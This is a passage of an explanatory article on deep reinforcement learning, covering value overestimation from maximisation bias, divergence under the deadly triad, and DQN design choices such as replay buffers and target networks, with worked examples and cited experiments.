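# Robustness of deep reinforcement learning agents: value overestimation, instability and the methods proposed to control them

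## How a deep reinforcement learning agent learns, and what unreliable behaviour means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards, without being shown the correct action. The agent might play a video game or move a robot arm. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned, so it can handle inputs as large as a screen image.

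Combining reinforcement learning with deep neural networks is powerful but easily goes wrong. Unlike an image classifier, which learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures, a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting, so the data change as its behaviour changes. In most of the methods described here, the numbers that the network learns to predict also come partly from its own predictions. Research on robustness in this field is about the errors that result, how much they harm behaviour, and which changes to training keep them small.

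### States, returns and action values

At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment then returns a reward $r$, which is a single number, and the next state $s'$. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

A good policy has to look past the next reward, because a move that earns nothing now may lead to something valuable. What the agent tries to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of future rewards with each later one discounted by a further factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

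$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount makes early rewards worth more than late ones. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at 15 steps away and 0.84 at 17. The discount also keeps the return finite when a task never ends. If no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so any estimate above that limit must be too high.

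The action value, or Q-value, $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity for the best possible policy. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally by taking the greedy action, the one with the highest value, in each state.

Murphy's overview illustrates these values with a vertical corridor of three cells and an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down. Leaving by the bottom exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move, including leaving by the top exit, earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving down has a value of 1 from the bottom cell, where the reward is immediate, 0.9 from the middle cell, and 0.81 from the top cell. Moving down is the greedy action in every cell, and its value falls with distance from the reward.

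### Q-learning

The agent does not start out with these values, and usually it has no model of the environment from which to compute them. Q-learning estimates them from experience. After each move the agent computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and moves one estimate towards it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(y - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The target $y$ is the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted value it currently estimates for the best action in the next state. The temporal difference (TD) error, $y - Q(s,a)$, is the gap between the target and the current estimate. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much of this gap each update closes.

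Suppose all estimates in the corridor start at zero and $\eta = 1$. In the first episode, nothing changes until the agent happens to leave by the bottom exit, which sets the estimate for moving down from the bottom cell to 1. In the second episode, the agent moves down from the middle cell. It receives no reward, but the cell it enters now has an action valued at 1, so the estimate for moving down from the middle cell becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. In the third episode, the estimate for moving down from the top cell becomes 0.81 in the same way.

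The values 0.9 and 0.81 came from another estimate, not from rewards. Training an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate is called bootstrapping. The alternative is to play each episode to its end and average the actual returns. Murphy notes that these averages have very high variance, because each return adds up many random rewards, and that the agent cannot learn anything until an episode ends. With bootstrapping, the agent learns from every step, but an error in one value spreads to all the values that depend on it.

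Q-learning is also off-policy. Its target assumes that the agent will take the greedy action next, whatever it really does, so the agent can learn about its greedy policy while behaving differently or reusing old data. It sometimes needs to behave differently, because an agent that always took the greedy action might never discover that another action was better. The usual remedy is to act at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and greedily otherwise.

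When Q-learning stores a separate estimate for each state and action in a table, the estimates provably converge to $Q^*$ as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. This guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table.

### One training step of a deep Q-network

A video game has too many possible screens for a table to hold an entry for each one. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a convolutional network, a type of network suited to images, and named the result the deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input is the last four frames of the game, because a single frame would not show which way a ball is moving. Each frame is shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network has one output for each available action, between 4 and 18 depending on the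 game, so a single pass gives the value of every action.

This network has weights $\theta$, and a delayed copy of it, called the target network, has weights $\theta^-$. One training step runs as follows.

1. The agent acts. With probability $\epsilon$ it picks a random action, otherwise the greedy one. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
2. It stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in the replay buffer, which in their experiments kept the most recent million frames.
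3. It draws a random batch of stored transitions, 32 in their case.
4. For each transition in the batch it computes the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$ with the delayed copy. If the game ended at that transition, the target is just $r$.
5. It changes $\theta$ by one gradient step that reduces the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$, treating $y$ as a constant.

The program periodically copies $\theta$ into $\theta^-$, so that the targets reflect more recent weights. The 2013 algorithm computed its targets with the current weights, and the 2015 version of DQN introduced the delayed copy to help prevent values from diverging. Many later agents update the copy gradually instead. Murphy describes a moving average that keeps about 99.9% of the old copy at each step and mixes in 0.1% of the new weights.

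Drawing at random from the replay buffer also makes the data within a batch less alike, since consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical. It also dampens a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If the greedy action is to move left, the newest data come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. If an update then makes right the greedy action, the newest data shift to the right, and learning from them alone could oscillate or diverge. The buffer reduces this risk by averaging over many past versions of the agent's behaviour.

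All of a network's outputs depend on shared weights, so an update for 32 transitions also shifts the values of states that were not in the batch, whereas changing an entry in a table leaves every other entry alone. The shared weights allow the network to handle screens that were not in its training data, but they also spread errors in one state's value to other states.

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN for 10 million frames on each of seven games, with the same architecture and settings. It beat all previous learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. They made one change for stability, counting every positive reward during training as 1 and every negative reward as −1. This let them use a single learning rate for all seven games, but it hid the difference between large and small rewards from the agent.

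### Actor and critic

Robots and other physical systems have a continuous range of actions instead of a set of 18. A robot has several motors, and each accepts any torque within a range. *Reward Machines* (2020) points out that DQN has one output per action, and here the number of actions is infinite. Finding the maximum in the Q-learning target would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for every transition in every batch.

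The standard way round this uses two networks. The critic takes a state and an action as input and estimates the action value. The actor takes a state and outputs an action. The simplest well-known version is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in 2015. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives a compact account of how it trains both. The critic learns much as in DQN, except that the actor's action takes the place of the maximum:

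$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The actor then learns to minimise $-Q(s,\pi(s))$, averaged over states from the replay buffer. The training algorithm calculates how the critic's output would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the actor's weights to move its action towards a higher value. The agent explores by adding random noise to the actor's actions. As in DQN, the targets come from slower-moving copies, but here both the actor and the critic are copied (*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, 2017).

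DDPG is still in use. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) applies it to physical systems described by such equations. DDPG is vulnerable to errors in the critic because it trains the actor to maximise the critic's estimate rather than the return itself. If the critic overrates an unusual action, training pushes the actor towards that action.

### The test environments

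Researchers test these methods mostly in simulation, where an agent can fail millions of times at no cost. Three collections of tasks recur.

The Arcade Learning Environment runs Atari 2600 games, in which the agent sees the screen, chooses from a small set of joystick actions and tries to raise the score. A popular variant, Atari-100k, allows only 100,000 steps on each of 26 games to test how fast an agent learns.

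*DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced the suite of the same name, a set of simulated physical control tasks with continuous actions and a common reward structure. According to *V-Simba* (2026), the smallest task has 3 state dimensions and 1 action dimension, and the largest has 223 and 38.

Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or picking up and placing an object (*Meta-World*, 2019). The usual measure is the mean success rate over the tasks (*Meta-World+*, 2025).

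### Four different kinds of unreliability

The word "unstable" can refer to at least four problems with such agents. These problems have different causes, and the earlier corridor example is enough to distinguish some of them.

Value estimates are biased when they are systematically above or below the return that the policy obtains. Suppose a network estimates the value of the last move in the corridor at 1.5 when the true value is 1. Bootstrapping carries the error backwards, so the estimates for the middle and top cells become 1.35 and about 1.22 instead of 0.9 and 0.81. All three are too high, but down is still the greedy action in every cell, and the agent goes straight to the correct exit. Bias changes behaviour only when it is uneven. If the network also estimated the value of leaving by the worthless top exit at 1.3, the agent would take that exit. Upward bias is called overestimation.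 One of its main sources is maximisation bias, which arises because the maximum in the Q-learning target tends to select whichever estimate is too high by chance.

Diverging values keep growing instead of settling at a wrong number. The classic example is a problem Leemon Baird constructed in 1995. In Murphy's presentation, it has seven states and every reward is zero, so the correct value is zero everywhere. A linear value function with eight weights can represent that answer exactly, but bootstrapped updates on data from a different policy still drive the weights to infinity. Maximisation bias cannot be the cause, because the method evaluates one fixed policy and never takes a maximum over actions. In the corridor, by contrast, a bias is passed along but stays bounded.

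Training runs vary by chance. The seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, determines the network's initial weights, the exploratory actions and the batches. Murphy warns that reinforcement learning experiments "can be very high variance", enough to make conclusions from them doubtful. Runs can differ even when the learned values are nearly perfect. If $\gamma$ is 1 in the corridor, moving up from the middle cell has the same true value as moving down, because an agent that goes up can still turn round and collect the full reward later. Small errors in the learned values, which differ between seeds, then determine which way the agent goes. With one seed it goes down and earns 1, while with another it moves back and forth between the middle and top cells for ever and earns nothing.

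The fourth problem can appear after training has ended. Suppose a trained Pong agent, on some screen, values moving the paddle up at 0.52 and down at 0.50. The action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, is 0.02. If someone alters the image too slightly for a person to notice, and this lowers the value of moving up by 0.03, the greedy action changes and the paddle goes the wrong way, even though the agent's weights have not changed. The agent's values on ordinary screens may still be accurate, and every seed may have produced an equally good player that is just as easy to mislead.

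These problems overlap in practice. A diverging estimate is also wrong, and a bias may lead one training run into a bad part of the game but not another, so their scores differ. But fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the others. Bringing inflated estimates down to the true return can leave the spread between seeds just as wide, and an agent with consistently excellent scores on ordinary screens can still fail on screens that differ by a few grey levels.

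## Why choosing the highest of several noisy estimates inflates values

Suppose a state offers two actions, both truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the Q-learning target uses the higher of the two. The higher estimate is −1 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and +1 otherwise. It therefore averages 0.5, although the true maximum is 0.

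The same thing happens with any number of actions and any kind of noise. If $X_a$ is the noisy estimate for action $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[X_a].$$

The average of the highest estimate is at least the highest of the estimates' averages. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, because the maximum is convex. It also follows directly. The highest estimate is never below the estimate for any particular action, so its average is never below that estimate's average, even for the action with the highest average. It is strictly larger whenever noise has some chance of lifting another estimate above that action's. The target in Q-learning should be the highest average, which is the value of the best action, but Q-learning uses the highest of one set of noisy estimates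 instead. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) relates this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overrated the item most.

### The size of the bias in one update

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, first worked out how large this bias can get in Q-learning. They assumed that all $m$ actions in the next state have the same true value, and that the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between $-e$ and $e$.

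To find the average of the largest error, first rescale the errors to run from 0 to 1. The chance that all $m$ of them fall below $x$ is $x^m$, so the largest averages $m/(m+1)$. Stretching the scale back to $[-e, e]$ turns this into $2e\,\frac{m}{m+1} - e = e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$. The target multiplies the next state's value by $\gamma$, so the target is too high by

$$\gamma\, e\, \frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

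on average. With ten actions, $e = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to $0.99 \times 9/11 \approx 0.81$. With two actions it is 0.33, and with the 18 actions of the full Atari joystick it is 0.89.

These figures are upper limits for errors of this kind because they assume that all the actions are equally good. If one action is so much better that no error can lift another above it, the maximum is always that action's estimate and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near the limit in navigation, where several movements often lead to equally good places, and near zero in games where only a few moves are good.

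Their result depends on a particular distribution of errors. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a lower bound that does not. Let all $m$ actions again have the same true value $V$. Suppose the errors in the estimates add up to zero, so that the estimates are right on the whole, and let $C > 0$ be the average squared error. Then

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

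The bound is tight, meaning that no stronger bound can hold under these conditions. For example, if four actions with true value $V$ have errors of 1, 1, 1 and −3, the errors add up to zero and the mean squared error is $C = (1+1+1+9)/4 = 3$. The bound is then $V + \sqrt{3/3} = V + 1$, which equals the highest estimate.

Suppose, for contradiction, that every error is less than $B = \sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. At most $m-1$ errors can be positive, because the errors sum to zero and are not all zero. If $n$ of them are positive, they total less than $nB$, and their squares total less than $nB^2$. The negative errors cancel the positive ones, so their sizes also total less than $nB$, and their squares total less than $n^2B^2$. The sum of all the squares is therefore less than $nB^2 + n^2B^2 = n(n+1)B^2$, which is at most $m(m-1)B^2 = mC$. But the squares sum to exactly $mC$ by definition, so at least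 one error must be at least $B$.

The bound shrinks as the number of actions grows, but it describes the most favourable case, where all but one of the estimates are slightly high and the remaining one is far too low. With more typical errors, the bias grows with the number of actions, as van Hasselt and colleagues found when they simulated independent, normally distributed errors.

### Overestimation without any noise

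The lower bound applies to a single set of estimates, whatever caused their errors, so it does not depend on chance. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this with an example that contains no randomness.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" gives an example in which the state is a number between −6 and 6 and all ten actions have the same true value in any given state. That value follows a smooth curve, either $\sin(s)$ or $2e^{-s^2}$. For each action, the paper fits a polynomial to the exact true values at the whole-number states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. Because each fit misses different points, the ten polynomials disagree, and their maximum lies above the true curve almost everywhere.

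A more flexible function made the overestimation worse. A polynomial of degree 9 matched all the points it was given, which one of degree 6 could not, but it strayed further from the curve between them. This matters for deep networks, which are very flexible, because Thrun and Schwartz had attributed overestimation to approximators too inflexible to remove their errors. A network can closely reproduce its training targets and still overestimate in the states between them. DQN overestimated to some degree in all 49 Atari games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested, even though Atari games are largely deterministic.

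### How bootstrapping accumulates the bias

The bias described so far comes from a single update. The fits in the polynomial example used true values as training data, whereas an agent that bootstraps learns from estimates that are already too high.

Let $b$ be the amount by which errors raise the maximum in each state, on top of any inflation already present. If the next state's estimates are right on average, the target is $\gamma b$ too high. One step further back, the target inherits that error and adds its own, so it is $\gamma(b + \gamma b)$ too high. After $k$ steps the excess is

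$$b\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^k),$$

which approaches $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$ as $k$ grows. The ten-action example has $b = 9/11$, or about 0.82. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the excess is 7.7 after ten steps and approaches 81, in a setting where rewards of at most 1 can never add up to more than 100. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it approaches only 7.4.

The figure of 81 is a worst case. It requires the same bias in every state, so the actions must be about equally good at every step, and the chain of states must be long enough for the sum to build up. Thrun and Schwartz, whose appendix contains this sum, also assumed independent errors and an environment without randomness. They pointed out that the errors of real approximators are usually not independent, and that how this affects the bias is hard to quantify.

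Van Hasselt demonstrates this accumulation in roulette, using an agent that stores its values in a table. The agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away, which ends the game and pays nothing. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents on average. After a bet the player is back in the same state, so the target for each bet contains the maximum over all 171 estimates. With a discount of 0.95 and one common learning-rate schedule, Q-learning produced values between \$22.63 and \$22.67 for every bet after 100,000 updates of every action, so an agent following these values would never walk away.

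### When inflated values mislead the agent

Inflated values change behaviour only when the inflation is uneven across actions. For example, DQN plays Pong optimally, even though van Hasselt and colleagues found that it slightly overestimated its returns there. But the inflation can become uneven even if every maximum is too high by the same amount.

In the corridor from the previous section, leaving by the bottom exit earns 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Suppose errors make every maximum too high by $b = 0.2$. Leaving ends the episode, so its target contains no maximum and its value stays at 1. Moving down from the middle cell gets a value of $0.9 \times (1 + 0.2) = 1.08$. Moving up from the bottom cell then gets $0.9 \times (1.08 + 0.2) = 1.15$, which is more than the value of leaving. Since the best move from the middle cell is still down, the agent goes back and forth between the two cells and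 never collects the reward. As training continues, both of these values approach $\gamma b/(1-\gamma) = 1.8$, which is entirely bias because moving between the cells earns nothing.

Thrun and Schwartz derived the general condition. In a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and none elsewhere, and with a repeated bias of $c$ per maximum, they expect Q-learning to fail when

$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

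For $c = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.83, so the corridor's discount of 0.9 is too high. Equivalently, failure begins where the accumulated bias, $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$, exceeds the reward for finishing. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) presents this condition as a proof that Q-learning "will fail". The original, weaker claim is that Q-learning is expected to fail when the bias is as large as possible at every step of the best path.

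They also looked at a milder case, in which the agent has learned every later value on the path correctly and only one update is too high. Long paths are still a problem, because discounting makes the values of neighbouring steps nearly equal far from the goal. On a 60-step path with five actions, they expect learning to fail whatever the discount unless the errors stay below about 0.0094, less than a hundredth of the goal reward.

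To test the analysis, Thrun and Schwartz trained a simulated robot with five actions to drive around an obstacle to a goal, using six kinds of approximator. The best one, which interpolated between stored examples, learned the task at many discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. With one of the less successful networks, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no true value could exceed 1. The experiment was small, with eight runs per setting, but it showed an upper limit on the usable discount factor even though several of the theory's assumptions did not hold.

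Overestimation from maximisation bias differs from optimism in the face of uncertainty, a deliberate technique for exploration. An optimistic agent gives rarely tried actions high initial estimates or a bonus, and the optimism fades as it tries them and gathers data. Maximisation bias enters through the updates, so it can inflate the estimated values of actions that the agent has tried many times. In van Hasselt's roulette game, a starting estimate of \$0 was already optimistic, since no action is worth more than that. The estimates rose far above \$0 as the agent gathered data, and they were still far above it after 100,000 updates.

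### Learning rate, discount and exploration

The roulette values of about \$22.65 came from a learning rate of $1/n$, where $n$ counts the updates of that action. With $1/n^{0.8}$, which shrinks more slowly, van Hasselt got about \$9.60. A rate of $1/n$ makes each estimate the plain average of all its past targets, so inflated targets from early in training count as much as later ones, and the estimate falls very slowly. If the highest estimate is \$22.65, the next target for a typical bet is $0.95 \times 22.65 - 0.05$, or about \$21.47. That target is more than a dollar lower, but at $n = 100{,}000$ the update lowers the estimate by only about a thousandth of a cent. Q-learning is still guaranteed to converge for this table, but the guarantee is of little use when training has to stop at some point.

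Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, varied these settings more systematically. Their two tabular tests were the card game blackjack and a nine-cell grid that van Hasselt had also used. In the grid, every step gives a reward of −12 or +10 at random, an average of −1, until the agent reaches a goal worth 5. The table gives the error in the estimated value of the starting state, where a positive number means overestimation.

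| Q-learning variant | Grid | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, decaying learning rate | +14.43 | +0.008 |
| Small constant learning rate | +0.095 | +0.026 |
| Discount lowered to 0.6 | +1.25 | not measured |
| Running average of rewards in the target | −1.42 | +0.031 |

In the grid, a constant learning rate of 0.05 removed nearly all the bias. At that rate, a lucky +10 moves an estimate only a twentieth of the way to its target, and the influence of old targets fades quickly. In blackjack, the standard version was already accurate, and the constant rate made the estimate slightly worse, possibly because it never averages out the remaining noise. Wagenbach and Sabatelli call their results preliminary, and two small tasks are not enough to establish a general rule for setting the learning rate.

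Lowering the discount reduces the bias, as the formula for accumulation predicts. Van Hasselt also mentions preliminary grid experiments in which Q-learning did worse at higher discounts. But a lower discount also changes the agent's objective. In the grid, the true value of the starting state is 0.36 at a discount of 0.95 and about −1.5 at 0.6, because the goal counts for less. Wagenbach and Sabatelli warn that an agent with a low discount may not learn the best policy for the original task. When they trained a DQN to balance a pole on a cart, however, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.999 to 0.97 cut the error from +1459 to +3.5, and the agent balanced the pole as well as before.

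There is less evidence on how exploration affects overestimation. Van Hasselt argues that a mostly greedy agent partly corrects its own overestimates, because it picks overrated actions more often and so collects the data that bring their values down. The roulette experiment updated all actions equally, so this correction could not occur. The argument is plausible, but neither van Hasselt nor Wagenbach and Sabatelli varied exploration separately to test it.

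### A feedback loop through rewarded actions

In all these cases, the errors could have been positive or negative, and taking the maximum favours the positive ones. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the self-reinforcing trap, another route to overestimation, in which the error is positive from the start.

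The inflation arises from the shared weights of a deep Q-network, in which all actions use the same layers but each has its own output. The network gives an action almost the same value in consecutive frames because the frames are nearly identical. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, earns a reward $r > 0$ and arrives in $s'$.

1. The update raises $Q(s,a)$, because of the reward.
2. Since $s'$ looks like $s$, the same update also raises $Q(s',a)$. It has no such direct effect on the other actions' values in $s'$.
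3. When the agent replays the transition, the maximum over actions in $s'$ is now more likely to select $a$.
4. The target becomes $r + \gamma Q(s',a)$, which includes the earlier increase, so $Q(s,a)$ rises again.

If the two values rise together and the maximum keeps selecting $a$, each replay replaces $Q(s,a)$ with roughly $r + \gamma Q(s,a)$. For $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the value goes from 0 to 1, then 1.99, then 2.97. It stops rising at

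$$Q(s,a) = \frac{r}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 100 here. That would be the correct value if the agent earned the reward again at every step for ever, whereas it may have earned it once. The loop therefore cannot make values diverge, but the limit is of little practical comfort. It equals the highest return that rewards of this size allow, so a check for impossible values would not catch the error. Chen and colleagues derive the limit for one transition replayed over and over. In real training, other transitions that start in states like $s'$ would pull $Q(s',a)$ back towards its true value, and how strongly they do so depends on what else the agent has stored.

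Their direct evidence comes from one Atari game, *Alien*. In each training batch of 32 transitions, they counted how often the greedy action in the next state was the action that the agent had just taken. With 18 actions, chance alone would produce about 1.8 matches per batch, and the counts stayed well above that. This is consistent with the proposed loop, but accurate values would also produce many matches, because a good player often holds the joystick in one direction for many frames. The count also covers all transitions, while the mechanism applies only to those with a positive reward, so comparing these with the rest would have been more informative.

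When a transition carries a positive reward, the remedy excludes the action that earned it from the maximum in the transition's target. This breaks the loop, but where repeating the action is best, the target has to use the second-best action and is too low by $\gamma$ times the action gap.

Chen and colleagues combined the rule with several other changes in one agent. The agent trains 16 networks, and one chooses the action that another evaluates. Each network predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single average. The agent also caps its targets and resets any layer in which a few weights have grown much larger than the rest. On the 26 games of Atari-100k, they compared it with BBF, a strong agent from 2023 that reuses its data heavily. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1. The new agent's interquartile mean, the mean of the middle half of the scores,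 was 1.070 against 1.045 for BBF, and its median was 1.045 against 0.917. Its plain mean was lower, at 1.799 against 2.247. Chen and colleagues averaged over "multiple random seeds" without giving the number, so it is hard to judge whether the difference of 0.025 in the interquartile mean is due to chance.

They also trained the agent on Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, and tested it on levels it had not seen. Its mean normalised score was 0.40, against 0.33 for PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly and does not choose actions by maximising over learned values. The new agent scored higher than PPO on nine of the 16 games, including *BigFish* (18.1 against 3.0), but did worse on others, such as *Maze* (2.0 against 5.7). The two methods differ in so many ways that the comparison is very weak evidence about the feedback loop.

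In the most informative experiment, Chen and colleagues removed only the rule from the agent and tested it on four Atari games. The rule clearly helped on *Alien*. On *Amidar*, *Bank Heist* and *Breakout* it made little difference, and in some cases the agent did slightly better without it. They suggest that *Alien* gives rewards often enough for the loop to do damage, while in games with rarer rewards a little self-reinforcement may strengthen a weak signal. That could be right, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and *Alien* is also the game in which they demonstrated the loop. The mechanism is credible, since it needs only shared weights and similar consecutive frames, but it is still unclear how often it inflates values enough to affect play.

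## Why values learned from other values can diverge

The inflated values in the previous section all had a limit, but bootstrapping can also make value estimates grow without limit. This happens when each update raises the target by more than it raises the estimate, so the gap between them widens and the estimate keeps growing.

Value estimates can diverge when an agent combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad in their textbook. DQN has all three, so researchers have to explain why it usually works as well as why it might fail.

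### Divergence with a single weight

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published an example in 1997 that is small enough to follow by hand. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) use it to introduce the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. Its simplest form has two states. The agent always moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then stays there. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The value function has one weight $w$ and gives $s_1$ the value $w$ and $s_2$ the value $2w$, so it can represent the true values exactly with $w = 0$.

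Suppose the training data contain only the move from $s_1$ to $s_2$. The target for $s_1$ is $\gamma \cdot 2w$, so the TD error is $(2\gamma - 1)w$ and the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. If $w$ starts at 1, the target is 1.8 and the first update raises $w$ to 1.08. But that also raises the value of $s_2$ to 2.16 and the target to 1.94, so the gap between $w$ and its target grows from 0.8 to 0.86. After 100 updates $w$ is about 2,200. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth, and $w$ diverges for any discount above one half. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar two-state example and describes the correct answer as a "repelling equilibrium". Here, $w$ stays at zero if it starts there, but the updates drive any other starting value away from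 zero.

The update treats the target as a constant, although the target also depends on $w$. The squared error it is supposed to reduce, $(1.8w - w)^2 = 0.64w^2$, grows with every step. Murphy attributes divergence in general to the fact that bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective.

Removing any one of the ingredients prevents divergence in this example. If a table stored separate entries for $s_1$ and $s_2$, updating $s_1$ would not change the value of $s_2$, and the estimate for $s_1$ would settle at $\gamma$ times that value. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return of zero, and $w$ would shrink by 10% per update. Using on-policy data would also prevent divergence.

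### Why on-policy data prevent it

An agent that learns from its own current behaviour also updates $s_2$, where it spends most of its time. The target for $s_2$ is $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$ and the estimate is $2w$, so the TD error is $-0.2w$. The gradient of the estimate with respect to $w$ is 2, so the update lowers $w$ by $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.2w$, or 4%. In an episode of ten steps, one update starts from $s_1$ and nine start from $s_2$. Together they multiply $w$ by $1.08 \times 0.96^9 \approx 0.75$.

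Even if the data include a few transitions from $s_2$, $w$ can still diverge. If both states appear equally often, each pair of updates multiplies $w$ by $1.08 \times 0.96 \approx 1.04$, so $w$ keeps growing. It shrinks only with at least two updates of $s_2$ for each update of $s_1$.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the general condition for linear value functions, in which a state's value is a weighted sum of its features. The average update depends on the matrix

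$$A = \Phi^\top D\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi.$$

Here $\Phi$ holds the features of every state, the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each state's share of the data, and $P$ holds the transition probabilities under the policy the agent is evaluating. Learning is stable if all eigenvalues of $A$ have positive real parts. On-policy data guarantee this, but data from a different policy do not. In the two-state example, $A$ is the number $-0.8d_1 + 0.4d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two states' shares of the data. It is positive only if $d_2$ is more than twice $d_1$.

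*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses this to explain the success of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that combined bootstrapping with a neural network but learned on-policy, from its own games. The survey's claim that any two ingredients of the triad are safe together is too strong, because the on-policy guarantee covers only linear functions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear value function for which bootstrapping diverges even on-policy.

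Baird's counterexample, introduced in the first section, applies the same mechanism to more states. The states form a star, and the policy being evaluated leads from every outer state to one inner state. All the states share one weight, which in the seven-state version counts once in an outer state's value and twice in the inner state's value. When the inner state has the higher value, updating an outer state raises the shared weight, which raises the inner state's value further. An agent following the evaluated policy would stay in the inner state and constantly correct its value. Baird instead samples all states equally, so only one update in seven starts from the inner state. Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, also attribute the divergence to this mismatch between how often states appear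 in the data and how often the policy would visit them.

One remedy, importance sampling, reweights the data to look on-policy. It multiplies each update by the probability of the recorded actions under the evaluated policy, divided by their probability under the policy that collected the data. These weights vary enormously over long sequences. For example, if the evaluated policy always picks one of two actions and the data-collecting policy picked between them with equal probability, a 20-step sequence has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a weight of about a million, and otherwise gets a weight of zero.

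### What a target network does

DQN computes its targets with a delayed copy of the network, so an update cannot immediately raise its own target. In the two-state example, the target for $s_1$ stays at $1.8w^-$ until DQN refreshes the copy, where $w^-$ is the copy's weight. Since $w$ approaches this target without passing it, $w$ grows by at most a factor of 1.8 between refreshes.

If $w$ is copied to the target network every ten updates, it grows by a factor of 1.52 per copy, or about 66-fold over 100 updates instead of 2,200-fold. If it is copied every 100 updates, it grows by a factor of only 1.8 over the same period, but after 1,000 updates it is still 357 times its starting value. No copying period stops the growth, and neither does updating the copy gradually. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that a target network slows divergence here but does not prevent it.

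Proofs that target networks stabilise learning rely on further changes to the algorithm. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) adds a penalty on large weights. In the two-state example, a penalty of strength $c$ lowers the point that $w$ approaches between copies from $1.8w^-$ to $1.8w^-/(1+c)$, which stops the growth if $c$ is above 0.8. But a penalty that strong also pulls correct values towards zero. The paper proves that, for linear functions with features of limited size and target weights kept within a fixed bound, the method converges to the solution of the penalised problem, which differs from that of the ordinary problem. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes another provably stable version of linear Q-learning, which combines a target network with truncation.

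In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) studied when an update with deep networks is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together. They used the answer to train agents without target networks, an approach a later section covers.

### How often deep Q-networks diverge

These examples show that divergence is possible, but not how common it is. To measure that, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games. They tested all 336 combinations of four bootstrap targets, three return lengths, four network sizes and seven ways of sampling the replay buffer. With three replications per game, this came to more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames each.

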